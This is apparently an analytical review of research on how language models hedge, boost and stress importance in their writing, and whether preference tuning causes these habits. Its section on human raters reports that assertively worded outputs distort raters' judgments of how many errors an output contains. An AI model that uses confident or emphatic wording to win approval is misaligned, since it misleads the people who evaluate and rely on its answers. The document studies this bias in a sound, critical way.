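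After chatbots became widely available, the students used "seem" and "appear" slightly less, but their use of "suggest", which the models use often, more than quintupled. "Suggest" is often a hedge too, as in "the results suggest that prices will rise". The students could therefore look more assertive or more cautious depending on which verb a researcher counted.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) made a similar comparison over time, using 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The 2024 papers were the first that could have been written with widely available chatbots. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, boosters rose from about 4.3 to 4.9 per 1,000 words, the largest change between consecutive three-year periods in the conference's 44 proceedings. Hedges barely changed, from 9.6 to 9.8.

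This rise may not mean that chatbots add boosters to academic prose, which would be the opposite of what the essay studies found. Kosch and colleagues' program counted words from a fixed list regardless of context, and the list includes "show" and "demonstrate". The program would therefore count "Figure 2 shows the login screen" as boosted, and part of the rise could come from a fashion for certain reporting verbs. The conference was also growing quickly and attracting new authors, and its papers were increasingly about AI. Several other changes in style began around 2021, before the authors could have used chatbots.

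The rise in booster density is modest. In a random pair of papers, one from each period, the later paper has the higher density only about six times in ten. Nobody knows which of these papers a model helped to write, so they are weaker evidence than the essays about how models write on their own.

### Boosters and hedges need separate answers

Studies of essays fairly consistently find that language models use fewer boosters than human writers. This was true of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small sample that included DeepSeek-V3, whether the researcher searched for five words or used Hyland's full framework. Signs of the opposite come from a persuasion task and from papers of unknown authorship.

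There is no general answer for hedges. Some results suggest that models hedge more than beginners and less than experts. Bagni's models used 10.8 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 7.3 for his students and 14.5 in the published research articles Hyland studied, and Bakhshi's models also fell between non-experts and experts. The British students don't rule out this pattern, since they may have been more practised writers than the Italian students. But the learners in Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura's study were also beginners, and they used more epistemic markers than GPT-3.5. The pattern also relies on comparing densities from studies with different word lists.

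The prompt may matter more than the choice of human writers. Bagni gave his models only a title and a length, and he suspects that this encouraged a detached style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed the density of hedges more than tenfold just by asking for a more or less confident style. Yet Toney and colleagues (2026), whose review *llm style* summarises, found that most of 17 papers on how human-like generated text is had not explored the effect of changing the prompt, and that too few had compared several models.

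## Statements of importance and empty expressions of doubt

In the essay comparisons, language models used fewer boosters than human writers, yet people often describe model prose as overconfident. They may get this impression partly because models favour expressions of importance, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "underscores the need for", which sound emphatic but aren't boosters. Models also use empty expressions of doubt, such as "this is a complex question", which sound doubtful but don't identify what is uncertain. Neither helps a reader much in judging whether a claim is correct.

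### What "crucial" adds to a claim

A writer who says "sleep is crucial for memory" claims both that sleep affects memory and that the effect matters a great deal. The writer can be sure of the first claim and unsure of the second, as in "sleep affects memory and may be crucial for it".

"Sleep is crucial for memory" claims more than "sleep affects memory", so it is less likely to be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that sleep affects memory, and a 60% chance that, if it does, the effect is large enough to be called crucial. She should then give the stronger claim a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, compared with 90% for the weaker one.

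A reader might have a reason to be more confident in a claim when the writer calls the effect crucial. Large effects are easier to detect than small ones, and a careful writer who uses the word has probably seen good evidence for the effect. But this inference only works if writers reserve "crucial" for large effects with good evidence.

"Underscore" can also lead a reader to take a claim for granted. "The results suggest a need for earlier screening" uses the hedge "suggest" to present the need as an inference from the results. "The results underscore the need for earlier screening" treats the need as already established. If a writer replaces "suggest" with "underscore", anyone counting markers will record one fewer hedge and no new booster, although the claim now sounds settled.

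### How often models use importance markers

In the continuation experiment in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, GPT-4o used "underscore" at 107 times the human rate, making it the model's fourth most overused word after "camaraderie", "tapestry" and "intricate". "Underscore" is not among the ten most overused words of any of the other five models, although both tuned Llama models used "prioritize" at about 25 times the human rate. Overuse of words that stress importance seems to be common, but the specific word varies by model.

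Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared 12 tokens from each of its endings with 12 from the journalist's original. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of the model's endings (about one in 19) and 16 of the journalists' (one in 6,250).

In news, "emphasize" is often a reporting verb ("the minister emphasized that taxes would not rise"), so the emphasis may be the minister's rather than the writer's. But here the model made up the rest of the sentence, so it supplied the emphasis too.

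The habit extends beyond English. Juzek listed the 200 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that GPT-4.1 mini overused most in each of 34 languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise", "stress" or "highlight" made the list in 24 of the languages, and nouns meaning "importance", "significance" or "priority" in 20. He also ranked the English words that two other developers' models overused. Claude Haiku's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4.1 mini's, where 1 would mean the same order, but Gemini's had a correlation of only 0.46, so these results may not describe every assistant equally well.

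### The same words in published research

Studies of scientific papers give less direct evidence but cover far more text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they used the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how many abstracts would have contained it in 2024 without chatbots, then compared the estimate with the actual number.

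Kobak and colleagues found that "underscores" appeared in 13.8 times as many abstracts as expected. "Crucial" was already common, so its ratio was smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was 3.7 percentage points higher than expected. If language models caused that rise, they were used on at least 3.7% of the abstracts. Combining "crucial" with nine other common words raised the minimum to 13.4%, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, so the researchers put the minimum at 13.5%. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish abstracts edited by a model from those written by people who had picked up its vocabulary.

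Hedges became more common in abstracts, as did boosters. The share of abstracts containing "potential" rose by 5.2 percentage points, more than the share containing "crucial", and "potential" is often a hedge, as in "a potential treatment".

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) compares word frequencies in engineering abstracts from 2023 to 2025 with the trend of the preceding eight years. "Underscore" was 24 times as frequent as the trend implied, and "pivotal" was 3.8 times as frequent. "Vital" stayed on its trend. If engineers had come to think that more things were important, "vital" should have become more common too, so it looks more as if a few favoured words spread.

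"Underscore" occurred 24 times as often as expected, but still only about 108 times per million words, or roughly once in every 50 abstracts. A ratio can be this large when the word was rare to begin with.

Even if every additional "underscore" in these abstracts replaced a hedge, that would explain only about a third of the fall in hedges. Cokyasar found that hedges fell 13% below their trend, or about 300 per million words, while "underscore" rose by about 100 per million. In the main text of the articles, "underscore" and similar words also spread, but hedges did not fall measurably.

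The word "crucial" has become very common in the main text of articles. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the open-access publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table shows the share of articles that used a word at least once.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 29.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
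| pivotal | 5.2% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| emphasize | 6.3% | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| importantly | 7.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

In 2021, readers had some reason to take "crucial" as a sign of unusually strong evidence. By 2025, three in five of these articles contained the word, so readers could infer little about any one article from its presence. "Importantly" became less common and, like "vital", is an older way of marking importance that did not share in the rise. Thelwall and Kousha think "notably" may have replaced it.

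### Importance markers in newer models

The best-known signs of machine writing have faded faster than the words that mark importance. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) had models released between 2022 and December 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts, and the newer models had dropped "delve" and "intricate". Published papers show a similar split. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers for a change after 2022. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, but "underscore" and "emphasize" topped the list of words that had surged and not fallen back.

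Some importance markers also seem to have peaked. In Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, "crucial" fell by 21% between the first and second halves of 2025. Kosch and colleagues found that words typical of AI rose sharply in CHI papers around 2024 and have since become less common, though lists of such words usually mix importance markers like "underscore" with other words like "delve" and "intricate".

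There is little evidence about the models people use now. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. It lists "inflated significance" as a formula to look for but doesn't measure how common it is. The figures for GPT-4o may not describe its successors, since "delve" went from being typical of model prose to being rare within about two years.

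### Belief or weight

Importance markers may change how much a claim seems to matter without making readers surer that it is true. If so, they don't belong in the argument about overconfident readers, but they can still lead to harm. A patient who reads "it is crucial to take this tablet with food" may be no surer that the advice is right than if she had read "take this tablet with food", but she may be more likely to follow it, which could harm her if the advice is wrong.

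Research on promotional language in science is relevant to whether statements of importance affect reader confidence, but doesn't settle it. *Hype or not?* (2025), which describes software for detecting such language in biomedical papers, cites two earlier studies for the view that "promotional and confident language can bias readers' evaluation of research". Because this claim groups promotional language with confident language, it doesn't isolate the effect of promotion. A reader might also rate a study more highly because it seems important, without finding its results any more credible.

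For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists in language processing to rate passages from papers in their field and GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to improve them. They generally found the model's versions clearer and more exciting. But the model had also changed the sentence structure and used longer words throughout, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of a word like "crucial".

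In a simple, direct test, researchers could show people the same claim with and without "crucial", then ask separately how likely it is to be true and how much it matters. They would need to include some claims for which the word is justified, such as "oxygen is crucial for human life", because, as *Hype or not?* notes, whether a word is promotional depends on its context. The counts above don't show how many of the new uses of "crucial" are exaggerations.

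### Doubt without content

Bakhshi quotes a policy report in which a model inflated importance and expressed empty doubt in the same sentence, writing that algorithmic systems raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Without the adjectives, the claim is only that these systems raise questions about equity, which few readers would dispute. "Profound" marks importance, while the other adjectives suggest that the questions are difficult but don't specify how.

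Bakhshi divides performed hesitancy into phrases about complexity ("deeply nuanced") and remarks about perspective or definition that the writer leaves unexplained ("from a certain perspective"). A word list would miss "deeply nuanced" and might count the "certain" in "from a certain perspective" as a booster.

He compared 75 texts by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by language models. The experts' texts came from magazines, newspapers and research institutes, and the non-experts' from Medium and a similar site. All the human texts predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 wrote 31 of the model texts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 12. The models received questions based on the topics of the experts' texts, with instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and discuss uncertainty honestly in about 1,500 words.

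| | Human experts | Human non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Bakhshi's genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Genuine markers as a share of both kinds | 83% | 76% | 68% |
| Divergence score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Texts with open-ended conclusions | 2 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 18 of 75 |

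(The shares in the fourth row follow from the two densities above them; the other figures are Bakhshi's.)

The models used empty expressions of doubt twice as often as either experts or non-experts. The two groups of people used them at almost the same rate, so the habit doesn't seem to come from not knowing the subject.

Multiplying the densities by the average number of sentences gives roughly 12 performed markers in a model's text and five in an expert's. Phrases about complexity make up 7.3 of the model's 12 and 4.6 of the expert's five. So more than half the gap comes from remarks about perspective or definition, which experts hardly ever left unexplained.

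The "genuine" markers include hedges such as "may" and "probably", boosters such as "certainly" and "clearly", and references to evidence such as "we measured", so a writer who added boosters to every paragraph would score as more genuine.

### Problems with the composite scores

Bakhshi combines these densities into a genuine-to-performed ratio. If g is the number of genuine markers per sentence and p the number of performed ones, the ratio is

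g/(p + 1)

He adds 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a text has no performed markers. He takes a result above 1 to mean that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, and a result below 1 to mean the reverse.

The expert texts show that this can't be right. They contain about five genuine markers for every performed one, yet their ratio is 0.283/1.057, or 0.27. Since p is typically around 0.1, the denominator stays close to 1 and the formula gives roughly g. A text would need more than one genuine marker per sentence to score above 1, even if it had no performed markers.

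The added 1 also changes the ranking. On Bakhshi's ratio, the models score higher than the non-experts, 0.217 to 0.172. Dividing g by p directly reverses that order, giving the non-experts about 3.1 genuine markers for each performed one and the models 2.1. The share g/(g + p) ranks them the same way as g/p and is undefined only when a text has no markers of either kind. Of the models' markers, 68% were genuine, the lowest share of the three groups but still a clear majority.

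His divergence score is meant to show when a writer's rhetoric exceeds the support for the claims. If r is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as rhetorical questions and lists of three, the score is

r × p/(g + 1)

He gives no average for r. If it is 0.2, or one device every five sentences, for both models and experts, the models' score is 0.2 × 0.114/1.242, or 0.018, and the experts' is 0.2 × 0.057/1.283, or 0.009. These are close to the averages he reports, 0.017 and 0.009, even though the calculation includes no difference in rhetoric.

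His counts of individual devices suggest the same. Models used more lists of three than experts (7.1 per text compared with 3.7) but fewer rhetorical questions (2.3 compared with 5.6). Adding mid-sentence corrections ("or rather") brings the totals to 9.6 for models and 9.7 for experts. He found no significant differences in the other devices. The models' higher divergence therefore seems to count their performed hesitancy a second time, and it adds little independent evidence that they use more rhetoric than their grounds justify.

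The score also fails on the example he uses to introduce the idea. He contrasts his cautious sentence about sleep deprivation and memory with one that begins "Without question" and calls the consequences "nothing short of profound". The second sentence flagrantly overstates its claim and uses several rhetorical devices, but it contains no performed hesitancy, so p is zero and the score is zero. The cautious sentence also scores zero, so the score can't be used to detect overconfident prose, even if it detects empty doubt.

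### How far to trust the doubling

The finding that models used twice as many performed markers depends on labels from a language model whose error rate is unknown, though it doesn't depend on either formula. The gap is about six markers per 100 sentences. An annotator that wrongly flagged six more sentences in every 100 of the models' polished prose would produce that gap even if there were no real difference.

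Labelling each sentence in isolation is especially risky for remarks about perspective or definition, because whether they are empty depends on what follows them. These remarks seem to account for more than half of the gap, so human coders should check them first, reading the surrounding text.

The instruction about uncertainty makes the result harder to interpret. Bakhshi thinks it probably reduced performed hesitancy, so models would show more without it. It is just as plausible that the instruction increased hesitancy, because a model that has to discuss uncertainty and a counterargument may pad its answer with phrases like "from a certain perspective". Repeating the experiment without the instruction would help decide between these explanations.

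He found no significant differences between the four models on his composite scores and concluded that the pattern holds for language models in general. But he had only 12 texts from Gemini and 13 from Claude, so he could have missed fairly large differences.

### Conclusions left open

Of the model texts, 24% ended without settling their question, even though the prompt had told the models to take a clear position. The figure was 2.7% for the experts' texts and 8% for the non-experts'. Bakhshi suggests that "remains an open question" may be a stock closing phrase that models have learned.

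Leaving a question open is sometimes correct, as his own example about the composition of dark matter shows. The annotation recorded whether a text ended in uncertainty, not whether the evidence justified it, and many of the topics came from philosophy and ethics, where uncertainty is often justified. The expert essays used for comparison may also be unusually decisive, since a magazine editor is more likely to publish an essay that defends a view than one that takes no position.

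An experiment with people suggests something similar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question.

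The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but the 27 people who used it extensively chose to do so and may have had weaker opinions from the start. A neutral essay is also not necessarily hesitant. "Money makes people happier up to a point" is neither a yes nor a no, but a writer can state it confidently and support it with evidence. It becomes performed hesitancy if she never says where that point lies or why it is hard to find.

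## Whether preference tuning is the cause

People who blame preference tuning for the way assistants express confidence usually argue that raters comparing two answers tend to choose the one that sounds surer, and that a reward model trained on these choices scores such answers higher. Tuning then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, so a slight preference among raters could become a strong tendency in the model. DPO trains the assistant directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

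An answer can sound more confident because it has more boosters or fewer hedges. If raters liked boosters, preference tuning would produce an assistant that often writes "certainly". If they only disliked hedges, it would produce one that writes mostly plain statements, which is closer to what the essay comparisons suggest.

### Models before and after tuning

Zhou and colleagues looked for the training stage at which confident wording appears. They gave their multiple-choice questions to three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (instruction tuning) and one with RLHF. They also compared the base versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with the chat versions, which had gone through both kinds of tuning. The base models and the GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they boosted. The RLHF models did the opposite.

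These models are all several generations old. The result also concerns the balance between hedges and boosters, which can reverse without any rise in boosters. Suppose a base model gives 30 hedged answers, 20 boosted ones and 50 plain ones. Tuning then reduces the ratio of hedged to plain answers to a fifth of its original value, and the ratio of boosted to plain answers to half. Out of 100 new answers, about 9 are hedged, 15 are boosted and 76 are plain. Boosters now outnumber hedges, although both have become rarer.

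### What raters chose

Zhou and colleagues searched four sets of preference data to find out whether raters like boosters. The texts that raters chose contained slightly fewer boosters than the ones they rejected, although the researchers had expected more.

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Containing a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

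In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than boosted ones. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Raters therefore seem to have liked plain statements best and hedged ones least. This explains a shortage of hedges much better than an excess of boosters. The prompts often asked for a statement of certainty, which discouraged plain answers, so the preference for boosted over hedged texts could also explain why the RLHF models boosted more than they hedged.

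The raters may have been responding to accuracy rather than to the hedges themselves. Models tend to hedge when their answers are less reliable, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests, hedged answers were right less often than boosted ones. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject more hedged answers, even without noticing the hedges. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its choices may not all reflect human preferences.

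*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment that deliberately varied how assertively outputs were worded. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of how many errors an output contained. Telling raters to choose the more accurate answer may therefore not remove the bias, because assertive wording affects which answers they think are accurate.

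This result doesn't contradict the preference data, because assertiveness is broader than boosting. "It's Nouakchott" contains no booster but is more assertive than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." The same paper reports what it calls preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness disproportionately.

### What the reward model learned

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on these datasets. They used it to score 183 pairs of a question ("What is the capital of X?") and a response, with the responses using 30 phrasings that language models often produce, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones -1.86.

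Reward scores have no natural unit, but developers usually interpret them through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

On this scale, two statements with equal scores would each win 50% of the time. The average plain statement would beat the average boosted one 96% of the time, and the average boosted one would beat the average hedged one 94% of the time. In the preference data, however, plain texts won only 52% to 55% of their comparisons with boosted ones, depending on whether "9% more often" means a ratio or a gap in percentage points.

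The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' preferences, but the two tests also used different material. A question about a capital has a one-word answer, so "I'm 100% certain" makes up most of the response and adds little. In a long answer, one such phrase matters less. The order of the scores is more reliable than their size, and that order matches the one in the raters' choices.

An assistant tuned with this reward model would drop both boosters and hedges wherever a plain statement was possible. That fits the shortage of boosters in model essays and counts against the popular version of the argument, in which "certainly" spreads because reward models score it highly.

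Some vague wording might escape the penalty on hedges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, offers a way to test this. A language model rewrites an answer so that it sounds comprehensive but mentions many aspects without detail. It then rewrites that vague version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. Both versions are rewrites because a preference model might otherwise score the vague one higher for being longer or for having been polished by a model.

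A similar pair of texts could show why assistants perform hesitancy. "This is a deeply nuanced question" might score well because it sounds thoughtful, while "I'm not sure" scores badly because it sounds ignorant. Preference tuning would then replace informative hedges with empty ones, which a simple count of hedges could miss.

### When the rater is a model

Developers can also use language models as raters, so a model's dislike of hedges could influence another model's training. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each of 504 conference papers, then asked six models to review each version and rate it from 1 to 10. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most one-sided preference. It scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the hesitant one higher for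 6%, and both the same for the rest. At the researchers' acceptance threshold, it accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the hesitant version for 2.8%.

The two versions differed in both hedges and boosters. To separate their effects, the team used word lists and simple rules to add or remove one kind of marker at a time, then had three of the models review the edited papers. Each cell in the table gives the share of papers whose score rose after the change, followed by the share whose score fell.

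| Change | Markers per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 | 7%, 23% | 6%, 39% | 26%, 40% |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | boosters from 3.2 to 1.4 | 14%, 15% | 14%, 23% | 28%, 31% |
| Boosters added to the hesitant version | boosters from 0.8 to 2.9 | 7%, 21% | 12%, 23% | 22%, 37% |

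Adding hedges lowered scores with all three models, as did adding boosters to the hesitant version. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The changes in hedges were about three times as large as the changes in boosters, so the table doesn't show that a single hedge matters more than a single booster. The drop after adding boosters is harder to explain by the size of the change. It may come from clumsy editing, since inserting "clearly" by rule into a sentence full of "may" and "appears" can produce prose that a careful writer would fix.

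Clumsy editing could also explain some of the penalty for added hedges, but probably not all of it. The hesitant versions that Claude Opus 5 wrote were fluent, and all six models still scored them lower than the original papers. The fluent confident versions had no consistent effect. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored them higher than the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower, and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly.

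Model reviewers therefore penalize hedges, as the human raters do, and likewise do not reliably favor boosters. But reviewing a conference paper differs from comparing two chatbot answers, and some of the penalty may be reasonable. A reviewer could take the statement that a method "appears to" work as a sign of weaker evidence, even when the reported results are identical.

### A small preference for certain words

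Importance markers need a separate explanation, because a dislike of hedges doesn't account for the spread of "underscore". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Each continued nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's, while "nuanced" appeared 0.6 and 51.4 times. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

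In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), the same researchers tried to find out whether raters like such words. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without words from a list of 21. They found no overall preference, but participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The method probably put the abstracts with the listed words at a disadvantage, because an instruction to use "surpasses" will make an abstract worse if nothing in the study surpasses anything.

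For their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward used abstracts in which the words occurred naturally. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and the tuned Llama model wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward discarded those with "delve" and other notorious words. They scored the rest by how many words they contained that the tuned model used more often than the base model, giving more weight to larger increases. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of about the same length. They recruited the 400 participants mostly from Africa, and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often use raters in the Global South.

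After excluding careless participants, the team had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, which was significantly different from 50% in a chi-square test.

That test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported its estimate of 52.4% as highly significant. But the reported statistic compares the estimate with zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the wordier version, when it should be compared with 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 49.3% to 55.5%. The result is compatible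 with either a slight preference for these words or none.

The results for "nuanced" are a further difficulty. It had the largest relative increase of any word between the base and tuned models, so if preference tuning caused this, raters should especially like the word. But the wordier version won only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put participants off. Tastes may also have changed since the raters who trained Llama made their choices, because readers have learned to associate such words with chatbots.

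Raters in this experiment compared whole abstracts, so even a firm preference would not show which feature they liked. The wordier versions may also have differed in sentence structure or in some other feature that appealed to raters, as the researchers acknowledge. The words that most distinguish the tuned model, such as "nuanced", "reliance" and "underscore", do not include boosters like "clearly" or "certainly".

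### How a slight preference can grow

A preference as weak as 52.4% sounds far too small to make a word 29 times as common. But tuning doesn't simply reproduce the raters' proportions. In the standard formulation, it maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of a text y is proportional to

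(old probability of y) × exp(r(y)/beta)

If two texts differ in reward by d, tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-reward text by exp(d/beta). A smaller beta means a weaker penalty and a larger change.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a text that wins 52.4% of comparisons has a reward advantage of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If the starting model was equally likely to write either version of an abstract, the tuned model would write the wordier version 2.6 times as often as the other with a beta of 0.1, and about 25 times as often with a beta of 0.03. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the 95% interval.

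| Beta | If the wordier text wins 49.3% | If it wins 52.4% | If it wins 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.76 times | 2.6 times | 9.1 times |
| 0.03 | 0.39 times | 25 times | about 1,600 times |

This calculation illustrates how a weak preference can grow. It does not estimate what happened to Llama, because the real beta is unknown and training may stop well short of the best solution. The 25 in the table is not comparable with the 29-fold rise in "underscore", because the raters compared whole abstracts rather than single words. If five favoured words shared the reward advantage equally, each would be worth about 0.019, and a beta of 0.03 would make each word only 1.9 times as likely.

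The table also shows that amplification can't make up for weak evidence. It magnifies errors in the measured preference as much as the preference itself, so at a beta of 0.03 the same experiment is compatible with a word becoming rarer or completely replacing its alternatives. Direct evidence of amplification comes from formatting. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work in which subtle differences in raters' preferences produced large differences in how models used features such as bold type and emoji.

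By the same arithmetic, preference tuning can also reduce boosters. If raters prefer plain texts to boosted ones by odds of 1.09 to 1, as one reading of the preference data suggests, tuning with a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a plain answer over a boosted one by about 2.4. Tuning could then remove more than half of an assistant's boosters, even if raters' distaste for them was too mild to mention.

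### Six families of models

Juzek and Ward's word counts came from one small model. The larger study by Juzek and colleagues used base and tuned versions of models from six families: Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version continued 42,000 biomedical abstracts published between 2012 and 2021, always choosing the most probable next token. The team then measured windowed prevalence, the share of fixed-length extracts that contain a word.

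They wanted to find words that became too common after base training, without counting words that the base model already overused. Let H, B and I be a word's prevalence in the human, base and tuned texts. Their measure, the triangulated preference shift, is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first part is positive only if the tuned model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second part subtracts any overuse in the base model. In the researchers' example, a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows. The first part is 8 percentage points, the smaller of 20 − 10 and 20 − 12. The second part is 12 − 10, or 2 points, so the shift is 6 points. If the base model had already used the word in 18% of windows, the shift would be 2 − 8, or −6 points.

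The measure is conservative. In the example, tuning raised the word's prevalence by 8 points over the base model, but the shift score is only 6 because the formula subtracts the base model's overuse a second time. A positive shift score is therefore fairly good evidence that something after base training made the word more common, but it doesn't equal the size of the increase.

Most of the largest shifts were in ordinary words such as "to", "these" and "this". Among importance markers, the average shift was 5.7 percentage points for "highlight" and 5.2 for "crucial", which fits the idea that tuning favours emphatic-sounding prose. But the hedges "potential" and "could" had similar average shifts, of 5.6 and 5.3 points, which does not fit the idea that tuning removes hedges.

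The explanation may be that raters dislike hedges that make an answer less useful, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", but tolerate or even like hedges that let a writer suggest a benefit without having to prove it. For example, a model that ends an abstract with "these findings could inform potential treatments" makes the research sound promising. Counting all hedges together would hide this difference.

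The models already overused other common hedges before tuning. The base models used "suggest" 9.6 percentage points more than humans did, and the tuned models 9.3 points more, so tuning can hardly be the cause. The base models also overused "may", by 3 points. Some of this excess probably comes from always choosing the most probable next token, which favours stock phrases such as "these results suggest that". Chatbots normally choose words with some randomness, so the excess could be smaller in practice.

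No booster such as "clearly" or "certainly" appeared among the 20 words with the largest shifts. This is consistent with the preference data but is weak evidence, because the measure favours common words. A rare word such as "undoubtedly" could become ten times as frequent without coming near the top of the list.

In five of the six families, the tuned version was closer to human writing overall than the base version was. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, however, the base version was closer in four of the six, and the tuned version's lead shrank in the other two.

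A companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), compared how strongly the shift affects each model family. It scored every model's text by how much it used the shifted words, then divided the tuned version's score by the base version's. The ratio was 1.73 for Falcon, 1.42 for OLMo, 1.41 for Gemma and 1.19 for Llama. Ratios above 1 are expected, because the shifted words are by definition ones that the tuned version uses more. But the differences between families suggest that the shift depends on how a developer tunes its models, and that Llama, the family in most of the earlier experiments, may be a relatively mild case.

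### The other difference between base and tuned models

None of these comparisons between base and tuned models can isolate the effect of preference tuning. The tuned models also went through instruction tuning, and either stage could have changed their wording. If the example answers used in instruction tuning contain few hedges and many uses of "crucial", a model will learn to write that way before preference tuning begins.

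Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, "preference shift", can't separate instruction tuning from preference tuning. The name can obscure this, as can their use of "preference learning stage" for everything that happens after base training. *Do LLMs write like humans?* found that the base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human vocabulary than the tuned ones, and it attributes the difference to "instruction tuning". But it uses that term just as broadly, and mentions both raters' preferences and the choice of training tasks as possible reasons. It says the cause can't be identified more precisely because developers don't document the process.

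Juzek and Ward reply that nobody has shown that instruction tuning causes the overuse of particular words, which leaves preference tuning as the most plausible cause. That is a reason to investigate preference tuning first, but it doesn't rule out instruction tuning. In their earlier paper, they listed fine-tuning data as a possible cause, along with the original training data, the model's design and the effect of asking for scientific prose.

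The words ChatGPT favoured were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in its own writing, so the model was probably not just copying its original training data. The words were also not especially common in any variety of English in a collection covering many of them. This is evidence against the popular theory that words like "delve" came from the English of Nigeria or another country where companies recruit raters, although the sample for most varieties was only about a million words.

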